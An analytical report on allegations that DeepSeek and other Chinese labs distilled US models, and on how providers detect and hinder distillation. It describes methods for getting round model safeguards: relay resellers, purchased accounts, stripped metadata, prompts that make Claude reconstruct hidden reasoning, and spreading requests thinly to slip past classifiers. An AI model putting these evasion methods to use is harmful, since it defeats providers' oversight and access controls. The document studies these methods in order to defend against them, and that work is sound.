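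The two parties also announced the finding differently. The Republican majority's release, *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025), dropped the word "likely" and presented unlawful training as a fact. The Democrats' release, *Krishnamoorthi, Moolenaar Release Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025), kept the word. Tech Policy Press noted that experts still disagreed about how DeepSeek had trained R1.

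### OpenAI's evidence to the committee

The committee's most detailed evidence was a letter from OpenAI, from which it printed one paragraph. OpenAI wrote that its review had found that DeepSeek employees circumvented guardrails in OpenAI's models to extract reasoning outputs.

OpenAI had become much more confident since January, when it wrote that DeepSeek "may" have distilled its models and that it was still reviewing "indications". It now attributed specific conduct to DeepSeek's employees. The company had presumably learned more in those eleven weeks, but the published paragraph doesn't show how OpenAI had identified the users.

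OpenAI also claimed in that paragraph that it had observed reasoning structures and phrase patterns in R1 that matched the behaviour of its own models. It said DeepSeek employees had used its models to grade answers and to filter and transform training data, and that DeepSeek had "likely" also used leading open-source models to produce synthetic data.

Of these claims, only the resemblance between the models concerns R1 itself. OpenAI was unusually well placed to judge it, because it could compare R1's visible reasoning with o1's, which was hidden from outsiders. Stray ChatGPT answers on the web would not easily explain a close match with text that OpenAI had never published. But OpenAI didn't say that it had made this comparison, and it gave no examples or measurements.

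The claim about open-source models slightly weakens the case that R1 depended on OpenAI. DeepSeek could run such models on its own computers without an account with any provider, and any skill it acquired from them didn't come from ChatGPT.

OpenAI also told the committee that DeepSeek, rather than a US laboratory, was the first company to deploy a model replicating its o-series. The committee put this at the end of its section on distillation, as though it supported the finding. The support is weak, because a developer could come first by copying or because its researchers were good and had concentrated on the right problem.

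### How much of the finding rests on OpenAI's word

Most of the evidence that readers can examine comes from OpenAI. The section on distillation has two footnotes, one citing OpenAI's letter, which is in the committee's files but remains unpublished, and the other citing OpenAI's Terms of Use. By contrast, the committee cited Chinese corporate filings for DeepSeek's ownership, and an outside analysis firm and news reports for its chips.

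The House Select Committee on the CCP had sources besides OpenAI. It reached its finding after meetings with "a number of U.S. industry leaders", who told it they had "high confidence" that the conduct had occurred. The committee didn't name them or say how many there were. Their confidence would be valuable independent support if another laboratory had found DeepSeek's activity in its own records, but it would add very little if they had heard about the problem from OpenAI or read the news in January. The report doesn't contain enough information to tell which, and all of the companies involved compete with DeepSeek.

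The committee gave no footnote for its most vivid claim. It wrote that DeepSeek personnel had "infiltrated" US models under aliases and bought dozens of accounts through a "sophisticated network of international banking channels", which hid their identities and payments. The committee may have seen payment records, which would be better evidence of identity than a style of prompting because payments can usually be traced. But the claim appears before the committee introduces OpenAI's letter, so readers can't be sure that OpenAI was the source.

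"Dozens" of accounts is a rough count, which the news coverage of the 2026 memo lacked, but it is little guide to the volume of data. Forty accounts that each sent one request every ten seconds would together send about ten million in a month. With lighter use, the same forty accounts could belong to a team comparing models.

"Highly likely" therefore seems to fairly describe what the committee had heard in private, but it is stronger than the published evidence justifies. OpenAI's letter is good evidence that the company believed DeepSeek's employees had collected its models' outputs, and OpenAI had better data than anyone else outside DeepSeek. The letter is weaker evidence that DeepSeek used those outputs to create R1. DeepSeek later denied the accusation in its R1 paper.

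The finding was still influential. Mahmood (2026) quoted it to the committee a year later and described it as a finding that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models to create R1, though the sentence he quoted refers only to "its model" and "leading U.S. AI models". He also told the committee that independent reporting had corroborated these claims. The January 2025 stories couldn't corroborate them by themselves, because they relied on OpenAI's statements and on people familiar with its investigation.

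### From R1's origins to continuing activity

OpenAI's accusation changed between the letter and the memo. In 2025 the main question was where R1's abilities had come from. By February 2026 OpenAI said that distillation was continuing and had become harder to detect.

| | OpenAI's letter, quoted in April 2025 | OpenAI's memo, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What DeepSeek employees got around | Guardrails in the models | Restrictions on who may use the models |
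| How they did it | Not explained in the published paragraph | Third-party routers and other ways of hiding their origin |
| What they obtained | Reasoning outputs, grades, and filtered or transformed data | Outputs for distillation, which their code collected automatically |
| Connection to a DeepSeek model | Similar reasoning and phrasing in R1 | A new release that OpenAI expected soon |
| Timing | Past | "Ongoing" |

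The routers are the clearest addition. A router helps someone reach a model, whereas guardrails affect what a user can get out of it, such as its hidden reasoning. The committee had already written about other disguises, including aliases and hidden payments. It would make sense for people to try a different one after OpenAI and Microsoft had blocked the earlier accounts.

The "multi-stage pipelines" in the memo were not entirely new. OpenAI had told the committee in 2025 that DeepSeek's employees were already using OpenAI's models to filter data and grade answers. These methods may have since spread to other developers or become more elaborate, but the published evidence doesn't show that DeepSeek moved from simple copying in 2025 to complex pipelines in 2026.

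Suspicion also spread beyond OpenAI's models. After DeepSeek updated R1 in mid-2025, some developers claimed that DeepSeek had taken material from Google's Gemini models, according to FDD.

The older and newer accusations need separate evidence. Proof that DeepSeek trained R1 on o1's outputs would make it more plausible that its employees were still collecting outputs a year later, but wouldn't show that they were. They could also have been collecting outputs in 2026 even if DeepSeek had used none from OpenAI to train R1.

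Neither OpenAI nor Microsoft appears to have published the results of their joint investigation. OpenAI had promised to share information as it learned more, but the closest it came in public was the paragraph that the Select Committee printed. That paragraph refers to "our review" without mentioning Microsoft, so it may not describe the joint work. When Bloomberg covered the memo a year later, it mentioned the investigation but reported no outcome. A statement from Microsoft would be particularly useful because its researchers reportedly saw the activity in 2024 and could explain why they connected it to DeepSeek.

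## How were OpenAI's access restrictions allegedly evaded?

OpenAI alleged that DeepSeek employees had used "obfuscated third-party routers" and other ways of masking their source. It didn't name a router or explain how the masking worked in the passages that reporters quoted. Later research on the trade in access to US models explains much of the mechanism, but it covers the market as a whole, not DeepSeek's own arrangements.

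### Following one request

CNAS sorts the clues a provider can use into four kinds. If an engineer in Hangzhou sent a mathematics problem directly to OpenAI's API, the prompt signal would be the problem and the model's answer. Identity signals include the account, email address, payment card and API key. Network signals show the request's IP address and whether it fits the account's registered country. Behavioural signals are patterns over time, such as the number of requests or a sudden switch to a newly released model. OpenAI would have all four kinds in this case, and could refuse the request based on the IP address alone.

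Now suppose the engineer uses a transfer station, an unauthorised reseller that relays requests to US models from places where they are not offered.

1. The engineer's software sends the problem to the station. The station's operator can see the prompt, the customer and the customer's address. OpenAI sees nothing yet.
2. The station attaches the credentials of one of the many accounts it controls, so the engineer's identity drops out.
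3. A server in a permitted country forwards the request. OpenAI sees that server's address and an account that may be in a stranger's name. It also sees the whole problem, because the model can't answer a question it hasn't received.
4. OpenAI's model writes the answer. OpenAI can add the exchange to the account's history, but that history may also contain requests from the station's other customers.
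5. The answer goes back to the station, which can keep a copy, and then to Hangzhou. OpenAI can't see this last leg or what the engineer does with the answer.

The disguise therefore works on who is asking and from where, and it blurs the pattern of use. It doesn't hide the prompt.

### Routers, relays and clouds

Other intermediaries hide different things. The table shows what reaches the company that developed the model, based on CNAS's analysis.

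| Route | Prompt | Identity | Network | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Visible | Visible | Visible | Visible |
| Commercial routing service | Visible | Often the service's own | The service's | Only the share sent to this developer |
| Self-hosted router | Visible | Visible, unless the user buys other people's credentials | Visible, unless the user adds another disguise | Only the share sent to this developer |
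| Transfer station | Visible | A purchased account | A relay server | Spread over many accounts and mixed with other customers' use |
| Cloud platform | Often hidden | Often hidden | Often hidden | Often hidden |

Commercial routing services are legal and popular. Software companies use them to reach many developers' models through a single connection, and to switch when one model is down or too expensive. As a side effect, these services hide the user from the model's developer, but they have their own customer records. CNAS points out that they have no obligation to share those records with OpenAI and little commercial reason to look for distillation.

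Users run a self-hosted router themselves, so no outside company holds such records. The router mainly divides traffic among developers, so each sees only part of a campaign. It doesn't disguise the user by itself.

Cloud platforms create a different problem because Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to other companies' models from their own data centres. A request for Claude through Amazon's service goes to Amazon, not to Anthropic, and Amazon promises customers not to share their prompts or the answers with the models' developers. Amazon can see all four kinds of signal, but CNAS notes that privacy commitments may restrict what a cloud company does with them, and that contracts can leave unclear who is responsible for stopping a campaign. A cloud company also loses less than OpenAI does when a competitor catches up, and all three platforms sell access to DeepSeek's open-weight models.

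OpenAI's phrase best fits a transfer station or a routing service with an added disguise, because a self-hosted router isn't really "third-party" and an ordinary routing service isn't "obfuscated". But OpenAI mentioned unauthorised resellers separately, so it may have meant something else.

On 8 September 2026, the US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI issued a joint advisory accusing six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, of large-scale distillation. According to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026), the agencies described central systems that controlled requests to many models at once, automatically removed identifying metadata and chose routes partly by price. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reported that when a provider blocked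 one route, the operators automatically switched to another.

This would take serious engineering, and it sounds like a private router that sends traffic through several of the channels in the table. But the advisory's description combines six companies, and SecureWorld's account links pooled employee accounts only to StepFun. The description therefore can't supply the details that OpenAI left out about DeepSeek.

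### Who else buys access

Most of the demand for transfer stations is probably unrelated to DeepSeek. Zilan Qian (2026), a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, found that the customers include students and professors, individual programmers, hobbyists, businesses, and smaller resellers who buy wholesale. The trade is fairly open. The Information's *How China’s Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market* cites an occupant of an ordinary office building in Beijing's university district who said that six of its roughly 30 tenants sell access to Claude and other US models.

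Academic papers offer one of the few ways to count legitimate users of unofficial resellers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang et al., 2026) examined the published code behind papers from two leading AI conferences in 2024. Of 92 projects that used a language model's API, 21 connected to at least one unofficial reseller. A further search for projects using the same services brought the totals to 17 resellers and 187 papers, most by researchers at institutions in places such as China where providers restrict access. These researchers needed a model for an experiment and had no official way to get one.

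Low prices also attract people. Qian reports that a transfer station typically charges one yuan (about 14 cents) for usage that officially costs a dollar. She says prices are generally 70% to 90% below the official price.

Chinese developers explain the discount as "one fish, three meals", meaning that the operator earns from the same customer three times. The first meal is cheap supply. Operators collect free sign-up credit, resell other people's unused allowances and divide one subscription among several customers. With heavy use, a flat-price subscription can provide far more than the same money would buy at API rates. Suppose a $200 monthly plan allows use that would cost $1,000 through the API. An operator who sells equal shares to five people at $50 each makes a $50 profit, while each customer pays a quarter of the API price. Some operators also buy accounts that criminals opened with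 stolen payment cards, though Qian couldn't establish how common that is.

Resellers can also make money by charging for an expensive model and sending the request to a cheap one, because customers can't easily check which model answered. Zhang and colleagues examined three of the 17 resellers closely, testing 24 connections that each claimed to lead to a particular model. Eleven failed a test that identifies a model by its characteristic answers. On a set of medical questions, a Google model scored about 84% through the official API and about 37% through the resellers. Companies that use resellers to collect answers for distillation face the same risk, since many of those answers might come from a weaker model, possibly a Chinese one.

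Customer data is a third potential source of profit for operators. Every prompt and answer passes through the operator's server, and programmers' logs are especially valuable because they contain real tasks and show which solutions people accepted. If operators sell these logs, a Chinese developer could train on a US model's answers without having an account. Several Chinese developers have said that the logs are the real source of profit, but Qian stresses that systematic sale remains unverified. Uren (2026) summarised Qian's findings in early July in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, but treated the sale of logs to Chinese model makers as established.

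*China warns of security risks in relay services for foreign AI models* (Jiang, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence agency, warned developers that relay stations could lead to privacy breaches and illicit data trading. CNAS raises a concern about the Chinese state's own access to the data, noting that some large stations send traffic over the networks of state-linked Chinese carriers, which must cooperate with the security services. But those carriers handle much of China's ordinary internet traffic, so their involvement is weak evidence that the state has any role in the stations.

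### How ordinary traffic hides bulk collection

Distillation requests are easier to hide among those of a large and varied customer base. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes one proxy network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. If someone spread three million requests evenly over 20,000 accounts in a month, each account would send about five a day among its users' other requests, too few to notice by looking at a single account.

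The provider does better by comparing prompts across accounts, because the intermediary can't hide the prompts. Thousands of similar requests for the same narrow skill stand out even when they come from thousands of places. But a provider can compare only the traffic it sees, and a campaign can use several providers and clouds.

Outsiders, by contrast, can sometimes see the relays but not the prompts. *80,000 relay servers help users in China* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the security firm Team Cymru confirmed 10,867 relays in eight days of scanning data and later more than 80,000. In one cluster in the United States, over 4,000 addresses in mainland China and Hong Kong connected to 304 relays. Over eight days, those addresses uploaded about 14 terabytes and downloaded more than seven.

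Team Cymru also found 17 relays that sent traffic directly to Anthropic's API, uploading about 58 times as much data as they received. It thought the volume could be consistent with large-scale automated querying but couldn't confirm distillation. The ratio doesn't fit well with the simplest kind of distillation, in which a short question produces a long worked answer. Coding assistants are a more natural explanation, because they resend large amounts of code and conversation at each step. Using Claude to grade answers or clean data is also a more natural explanation, because the developer uploads a long text and needs only a short verdict.

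Qian argues that the White House and Anthropic misread this market by treating the proxies as something Chinese labs designed for extraction. She is right about the market but somewhat unfair to Anthropic, which wrote that the labs buy from commercial resellers with other customers. The two accounts are compatible, because a lab doesn't need to build a hidden network if thousands of programmers already pay for one.

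### Why banned accounts come back

When a provider bans an account, a reseller loses only one of the accounts in its stock. Resellers usually get these accounts from separate suppliers, who register or buy them in bulk, get them through phone checks and arrange foreign payment. Most of these suppliers never deal with the final customer. When a provider adds an identity check, people find ways to sell accounts that have passed it. Qian describes agents who travel to poorer countries to recruit real people to complete the verification in person.

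This division of labour makes the trade hard to stop. If a provider shuts down one station's accounts, a replacement can be running within hours, because the suppliers have other accounts and the customers still want access. CNAS found that one large reseller lists a "ban cost" among its normal operating expenses. Such a business loses money on a banned account only if the ban comes before the account has earned back its price.

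Blocking the servers is no easier. The relays that Team Cymru first confirmed were on 457 different networks, and no hosting company had more than about 11% of them. A broad block would also cut off legitimate businesses that use the same networks. There is often no obvious company to sue either. Zhang and colleagues found that individuals who disclosed no clear identity ran 15 of the 17 resellers. Four of the 17 had closed by the time the researchers finished writing, but that may not mean much because operators can reopen under other names.

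### Linking an account to a DeepSeek employee

Traffic through a router is therefore weak evidence against DeepSeek in particular. A large number of people in China use one, and many of them ask difficult technical questions. OpenAI would need further evidence to show that a DeepSeek employee sent the requests.

Some of the evidence only connects accounts with each other. Anthropic reported that DeepSeek's accounts showed identical patterns, shared payment methods and coordinated timing. The September advisory likewise lists similar registration and payment details as a warning sign. But a transfer station could produce all of these while serving unrelated customers, because it pays for the accounts and distributes requests among them. Payment records are especially unhelpful in that case, since the customer pays the station and the provider's records lead to whoever supplied the account.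 They would be more useful if DeepSeek's staff had bought accounts themselves, as the Select Committee claimed in 2025.

Identifying who sent a request requires information that is tied to the user and still present when the request arrives. Anthropic said it traced the DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers by examining request metadata, the technical details that accompany a prompt. For another Chinese company, Moonshot, it said it matched metadata to the public profiles of senior staff. It also compared internet addresses, and in some cases other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms. This is the right kind of evidence, but Anthropic didn't publish the metadata, so outsiders can't tell whether the matches were persuasive, such as a username found on one researcher's public profile, or weak, such as a common surname.

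Other traces could serve the same purpose. An employee might forget just once to use the router and connect from the office, or paste in a document that mentions an unreleased model. The router's operator might hand over its customer records, voluntarily or under a court order. If Chinese companies now strip metadata automatically, as the advisory alleges, providers will have to rely more on users' mistakes and on records held by others.

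OpenAI hasn't said which of these it has. In its quoted sentence, OpenAI says it "observed" accounts associated with DeepSeek employees, while Bloomberg's paraphrase in the Taipei Times is softer, attributing the finding to an internal review that "suggests" as much. OpenAI could have learned both who the users were and what code they had written from their ChatGPT prompts. Programmers routinely ask ChatGPT for help with their code, and an employee who did so while building a tool to reach US models would have shown OpenAI the tool. This is speculation, but it would explain why OpenAI wrote of accounts "developing methods" to get round its restrictions. A log of such prompts would be far better evidence than the use of a router.

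## How do US labs detect and hinder distillation, and how well does it work?

In the passages of the memo that reporters quoted or paraphrased, OpenAI mentioned two defences, limiting where people may use its models and removing users who appear to be distilling them. Anthropic published a fuller list of defences eleven days later. The clearest public evidence of Google's defences concerns how Gemini's API handles reasoning traces.

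### Identity checks, classifiers and bans

Anthropic tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, which it called the most commonly exploited routes for setting up fraudulent accounts. Honest students and founders have to pass the same checks, and small start-ups have less paperwork to show than large companies. The checks establish only who opened an account, so they do little to stop people from trading accounts that have already been verified.

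After sign-up, labs rely mainly on classifiers, programs that sort traffic automatically. Anthropic has built several to recognise distillation, including attempts to make Claude write out its reasoning, along with tools for finding coordinated groups of accounts. It published an approximation of one suspicious prompt, with instructions for Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its insights with "complete and transparent reasoning". Many real analysts would write something similar, but Anthropic treats it as a sign of distillation when variations arrive tens of thousands of times, through hundreds of coordinated accounts, and all target the same narrow skill.

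Other warning signs are cruder. The September advisory lists new accounts that go straight to maximum use, according to AFCEA's *CISA Warns AI Companies of Malicious Knowledge Distillation Campaigns*, but a start-up that has just launched a popular app might do the same. Toner told senators that many ways of curbing distillation would probably also flag legitimate activity and create barriers for ordinary customers.

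Comparing requests over time also requires the provider to keep them. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog rud.is, Anthropic is moving towards keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days, even for customers who had chosen to have nothing kept. Anthropic's stated purpose is to catch cyberattacks and bioweapons work spread over many requests, but the same records would also help it find distillation. Keeping them gives honest customers less privacy.

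Labs may still detect distillation late. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) judged from public reports that labs probably recognise campaigns only in hindsight, from groups of related requests. Anthropic caught one campaign, by the Chinese company MiniMax, while it was running, but the campaign still produced more than 13 million exchanges.

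Once a provider is confident enough, it can ban the account. Resellers budget for bans, but a customer banned by mistake may lose a service their business depends on. That customer at least knows what happened and can complain.

### Grading requests and forbidden subjects

Requests to grade answers are especially hard to police. Anthropic said DeepSeek's accounts had Claude grade answers against a rubric, so that it served as a reward model for reinforcement learning. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, describes two related methods in its *Issue Brief* (2026). A distiller can ask the model to explain its full grading method, or give it a chain of thought to criticise and improve. The Forum acknowledges that people also use all of these methods for benign purposes.

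Anthropic's published list doesn't include a tool specifically for handling requests to grade answers. In principle, a provider could look at the answers a customer submits. If they address the same problems week after week and steadily improve, they may come from a model in training. But a company refining its own customer-service bot would produce the same pattern. Refusing all grading requests would block a common use of these models, since many developers rely on them to test software.

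A provider can more easily refuse to answer questions on a whole subject. Javaheri and colleagues report that Anthropic's safeguards against cybersecurity queries stopped a rival developer from using Claude Fable 5, a mid-2026 model, to improve its own model's cyber skills. This works because the distiller gets no useful output. Legitimate security engineers may get none either, which Javaheri and colleagues consider a sensible trade-off in that field. It would be much less sensible for mathematics or ordinary programming, where refusals would drive away a large share of paying customers.

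### Hiding the reasoning

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google withhold their models' full reasoning traces. Their APIs return a summary of the reasoning and the complete final answer, according to Javaheri and colleagues. The summary makes it harder for an honest user to find the step where a model went wrong. It also has a benefit unrelated to distillation, because a full trace can leak passwords and API keys the model has memorised.

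Anthropic went further with Fable 5. An AI agent writes short passages between its actions, for example to explain why it is about to open a file, and these reveal some of its reasoning. According to rud.is, Anthropic has a smaller model paraphrase and shorten passages of 50 to 500 tokens. To test its defences, Anthropic fine-tuned base models on transcripts from real use. The defences clearly reduced how much these models gained in agentic coding and cyber skills, but the results for biology were mixed. Anthropic described the defences as "not yet highly robust" against people who try to get round them.

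Distillers can get around hidden reasoning in several known ways. Anthropic said that DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out. The result may differ from the model's original reasoning, but a student model can still learn from it. Researchers also found a flaw that let them recover full hidden traces from some commercial models. Google had fixed it for Gemini by the time Javaheri and colleagues ran their experiments, but they could still exploit it in Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini. They reported their results to all three companies before publishing.

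Their main experiment was simpler. They gave a weak model the summaries and final answers, had it fill in the missing steps, and trained a student on these reconstructed traces. They first tried this with open models, where they could compare the reconstructions with the originals. The student was a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. Immediately after distillation, the student trained on reconstructions did worse than one trained on full traces. After both went through reinforcement learning, the gap essentially disappeared on the two harder mathematics tests. They got similar results with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini.

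Distillation gave this Llama model a modest advantage in the paper's comparison of training methods. The model averaged about 16% on the two harder tests after reinforcement learning alone, and 21.5% after distillation on full traces followed by reinforcement learning.

The gap can close because reinforcement learning needs only occasional successes to reward. If a student solves a problem with probability $p$ on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

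$$1-(1-p)^k$$

If $p$ is 1%, the student has a 72% chance of solving the problem at least once in 128 attempts, and training can then make that success more frequent. Training has nothing to reward if $p$ is zero, because the student never succeeds. A rough trace that raises $p$ from zero to 1% may therefore be nearly as useful as a perfect one.

This is a reason to discount Anthropic's result somewhat, because Anthropic measured its student models right after fine-tuning, without further reinforcement learning. But Javaheri and colleagues tested only mathematics, with student models of at most 3 billion parameters. Summaries might lose more of what matters in a long programming task, though Javaheri and colleagues expect similar attacks to work there too.

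### Making the traces bad teachers

A provider that wants to show customers the full reasoning could try to make it poor training material. In *Antidistillation Sampling*, Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025) proposed changing how the provider's model chooses each token so that its text still leads to the right answer but harms a model trained on it.

The provider doesn't know which student a distiller will train, so it uses a stand-in, called the proxy. Let $\theta$ be the proxy's parameters and $\ell(\theta)$ its loss on a skill that the provider wants to protect, such as mathematics. A higher loss means worse mathematics. If the proxy trained for one small step of size $\eta$ on a token $x$, following the text $c$ so far, its loss would change by

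$$\Delta(x) = \ell\big(\theta + \eta\,\nabla_\theta \log p_{\text{proxy}}(x\mid c;\theta)\big) - \ell(\theta)$$

A positive $\Delta(x)$ means that learning this token makes the proxy worse. Calculating it separately for every token in the vocabulary would be far too slow. For very small steps, though, $\Delta(x)/\eta$ approaches the inner product of two gradients:

$$\big\langle \nabla_\theta\,\ell(\theta),\ \nabla_\theta \log p_{\text{proxy}}(x\mid c;\theta)\big\rangle$$

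The order of the two doesn't matter, and this gives a shortcut. The provider computes $g=\nabla_\theta\,\ell(\theta)$ once and saves a copy of the proxy that it has moved a small distance $\epsilon$ in that direction, which makes the copy slightly worse at mathematics. It can then estimate the harm of every token at once by running both versions:

$$\hat\Delta(x) = \frac{\log p_{\text{proxy}}(x\mid c;\theta+\epsilon g)-\log p_{\text{proxy}}(x\mid c;\theta)}{\epsilon}$$

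In other words, the most harmful tokens are the ones that become likelier when the proxy gets worse at mathematics. The teacher then draws its next token with probability proportional to

$$\exp\!\left(\frac{\log p_{\text{teacher}}(x\mid c)}{T}+\lambda\hat\Delta(x)\right)$$

where $T$ is the temperature and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the defence. The table shows the effect on three possible tokens, with invented numbers and a temperature of 1.

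| Next token | Teacher's own probability | Estimated harm | Probability at λ = 1 | Probability at λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "so" | 60% | −0.5 | 34.8% | 6.0% |
| "then" | 38% | 0.5 | 60.0% | 76.1% |
| "rodent" | 2% | 1.0 | 5.2% | 17.9% |

The teacher model mostly swaps one sensible word for another at the lower strength, but produces nonsense almost a fifth of the time at the higher strength.

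The teacher in Savani and colleagues' experiment was a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs. The proxy was a smaller Qwen model and the student was a Llama model, so the defence had to work across model families. It could lower the student's accuracy below its level before distillation while the teacher still solved 70% of the problems. Raising the temperature, which makes the teacher's text more random, had the same effect on the student only when the teacher's accuracy fell to 20%.

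This is a large improvement on the cruder method, but a drop to 70% accuracy is still large. At a weaker setting, the same teacher scored 82%. Accuracy also understates the harm to honest users. In one sample from a teacher that still scored about 71%, the trace for a question about a painter's sales repeated the word "fiber" and described the model's main role as providing XML-RPC requests, a kind of message between computers, before the model solved the problem correctly. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) reports similar behaviour, including traces that switch language in reply to an English question, and argues that tests of such defences should measure whether the reasoning remains readable.

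A distiller can also spot garbled traces and discard them. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) therefore proposes changing only a few influential parts of a trace, to make the changes harder to detect. *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) reformulates the teacher's traces without changing how the teacher generates them, which preserves the teacher's ability to answer correctly. This method hindered students with up to 32 billion parameters, a more realistic size than in most of this research.

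Javaheri and colleagues tested whether antidistillation sampling still works when the distiller continues with reinforcement learning. They used a student with half a billion parameters and three strengths of poisoning, which cut the teacher's accuracy by 10%, 30% and 86% of its normal level. All three strengths hurt the student after distillation, but after reinforcement learning the students at the two lower strengths almost caught up with the unpoisoned one. Only the highest strength did lasting damage, and it would make the teacher useless to customers.

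The paper's results for the same student without poisoning help to interpret this:

| Training | Average accuracy on three mathematics tests |
|---|---|
| None | 24.3% |
| Distillation only | 35.8% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 40.3% |
| Distillation, then reinforcement learning | 41.6% |

Once this student has had reinforcement learning, distillation adds only 1.3 percentage points. Poisoning therefore had little advantage to remove, so the experiment is a weak test of whether it can remove a large one. It does show that a defence can look effective after distillation and make almost no difference to the finished model. Javaheri and colleagues also doubt that a provider would accept even the 10% loss, since customers could move to a competitor.

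### Watermarks that pass to the student

Watermarking aims to produce evidence after distillation has taken place. In a common design, the provider uses a secret key to divide the vocabulary into two halves at each step and makes the model slightly favour one of them, the "green" half. Readers shouldn't notice. Someone with the key can count the green tokens, $G$, in a text of $n$ tokens and calculate

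$$z = \frac{G-n/2}{\sqrt{n/4}}$$

Ordinary text should give a $z$ near zero. If 5,200 of 10,000 tokens are green, $z$ is 4, which would happen by chance about once in 30,000 tests if the tokens were independent. A student trained on enough watermarked text may learn the same slight preference for green tokens. The provider could then test the student's own output, which is easy if the student is an open-weight model because anyone can generate as much text from it as the test needs.

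A stronger watermark is easier to detect but distorts more of what honest users read, especially in code, where often only one token is correct. The distiller can also have another model rephrase the answers before training. Javaheri and colleagues note that methods based on subtle patterns in text often fail when someone rewords it. If the distiller collects grades instead, a score such as 7 out of 10 is too short to carry a watermark. Even a positive result wouldn't be conclusive, because the student model could have learned the pattern from watermarked text that other people had posted online.

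Neither Anthropic's list of defences nor the quoted parts of OpenAI's memo mention a watermark.

### Worse answers for suspected distillers

The September advisory suggested that providers take the more aggressive step of subtly altering their answers to suspected distillers without telling them, while informing legitimate researchers, according to The Next Web.

A distiller that is secretly given slightly flawed answers may keep paying for them and train on them, whereas a banned one knows at once to switch accounts. But the flaws have to be serious enough to harm the student model and subtle enough to pass the distiller's checks. This is difficult in mathematics and programming, where the distiller can check the final answer or run the code.

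The Next Web objected that every false positive is an ordinary customer who gets worse answers and has no way to know. A programmer, for example, might put a faulty function into a product. Covert alteration is harsher than a ban in one respect, because the customer doesn't know to appeal. The exception for legitimate researchers doesn't solve the problem, because a provider that could reliably recognise them would already have few false positives. Some academics running ordinary experiments also use unofficial resellers, so altered answers could end up in published research.

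Even a small error rate would affect many people, because distillers are rare. Suppose a provider has 10 million accounts, of which 20,000 belong to distillers. A classifier flags 90% of the distillers and wrongly flags 0.5% of everyone else. It correctly flags 18,000 accounts, but also 49,900 honest ones. If $\pi$ is the share of accounts that distil, $s$ the share of those that the classifier catches and $f$ the false-positive rate, the probability that a flagged account really is distilling is

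$$\frac{s\pi}{s\pi+f(1-\pi)} = \frac{0.9\times0.002}{0.9\times0.002+0.005\times0.998}\approx 27\%$$

Nearly three in four flagged accounts would be honest. The provider can demand stronger evidence before it acts, but it will then miss more distillers. With the same assumed accounts, the choice might look like this:

| Distillers caught | False-positive rate | Distilling accounts flagged | Honest accounts flagged | Honest share of flagged accounts |
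|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% | 18,000 | 49,900 | 73% |
| 70% | 0.05% | 14,000 | 4,990 | 26% |
| 50% | 0.005% | 10,000 | 499 | 5% |

These rates are invented, and no provider has published its real ones. The strictest setting might be acceptable for bans that customers can appeal. It is harder to accept for covertly altering answers, because 499 customers would get bad answers without knowing it. A provider could reduce that number by altering answers only for accounts already linked to a known campaign, but it could ban those accounts on the same evidence.

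### Sharing data between companies

A campaign spread over several providers is easier to detect if they share what they find. Anthropic says it shares technical indicators with other AI labs, cloud companies and the authorities. The Frontier Model Forum has also begun helping its members share information.

In June 2026, CNAS identified gaps in the Forum's coverage. Elon Musk's xAI was not a member, although the September advisory later listed its Grok models among DeepSeek's targets. CNAS also wanted commercial routing services such as OpenRouter to take part, because they hold customer records that the labs don't have.

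American law makes companies cautious about sharing more information. One concern is antitrust, since competitors that jointly decide which customers to refuse can look like a cartel. In 2014, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information should not raise antitrust concerns, and Congress added a legal exemption in 2015. But those rules were written for malware and network intrusions. A distiller misuses a service that the provider sells, and CNAS thinks signals of this don't fit neatly into the existing framework.

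The other obstacle is the Stored Communications Act, which restricts what providers may disclose about their customers' messages and records. It has an exception for protecting "the rights or property of the provider". This exception may cover a warning about distillation, but nobody has settled whether it covers routine sharing across an industry.

CNAS proposes that companies exchange hashes, short codes computed from prompts, as internet companies already do for terrorist material. Two labs with matching codes would know they had received the same prompt without showing it to each other. But distillers vary their prompts, and changing a single letter completely changes an ordinary hash. So the labs would need codes that stay similar for similar prompts, which would probably reveal more about what customers had written.

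### Collection after the defences

OpenAI said in the memo that distillation had continued despite its defences, and Anthropic later gave more specific figures. Lawfare reported that, according to Anthropic, operators affiliated with Alibaba generated 28.8 million exchanges with Claude between 22 April and 5 June 2026, through more than 25,000 fraudulent accounts. This was two months after Anthropic had announced stronger defences, and well above the 16 million exchanges it had reported for three companies together in February. The average was 640,000 exchanges a day, but no more than about 26 a day per account.

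The evidence that DeepSeek itself continued is weaker. In September, Anthropic said it had disrupted attacks from seven China-based labs, including DeepSeek, according to the Reuters story *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (Internazionale, 2026). But Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers a period that began in December 2025, before the February measures, so this statement alone doesn't show that DeepSeek collected anything after them.

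These figures show that the defences didn't stop large-scale collection, but not how much they reduced it. The figures may also have risen partly because Anthropic got better at detecting campaigns. Better measures would be how many exchanges an account completes before its provider bans it, or how much distillers pay for each usable answer, but the labs haven't published either.

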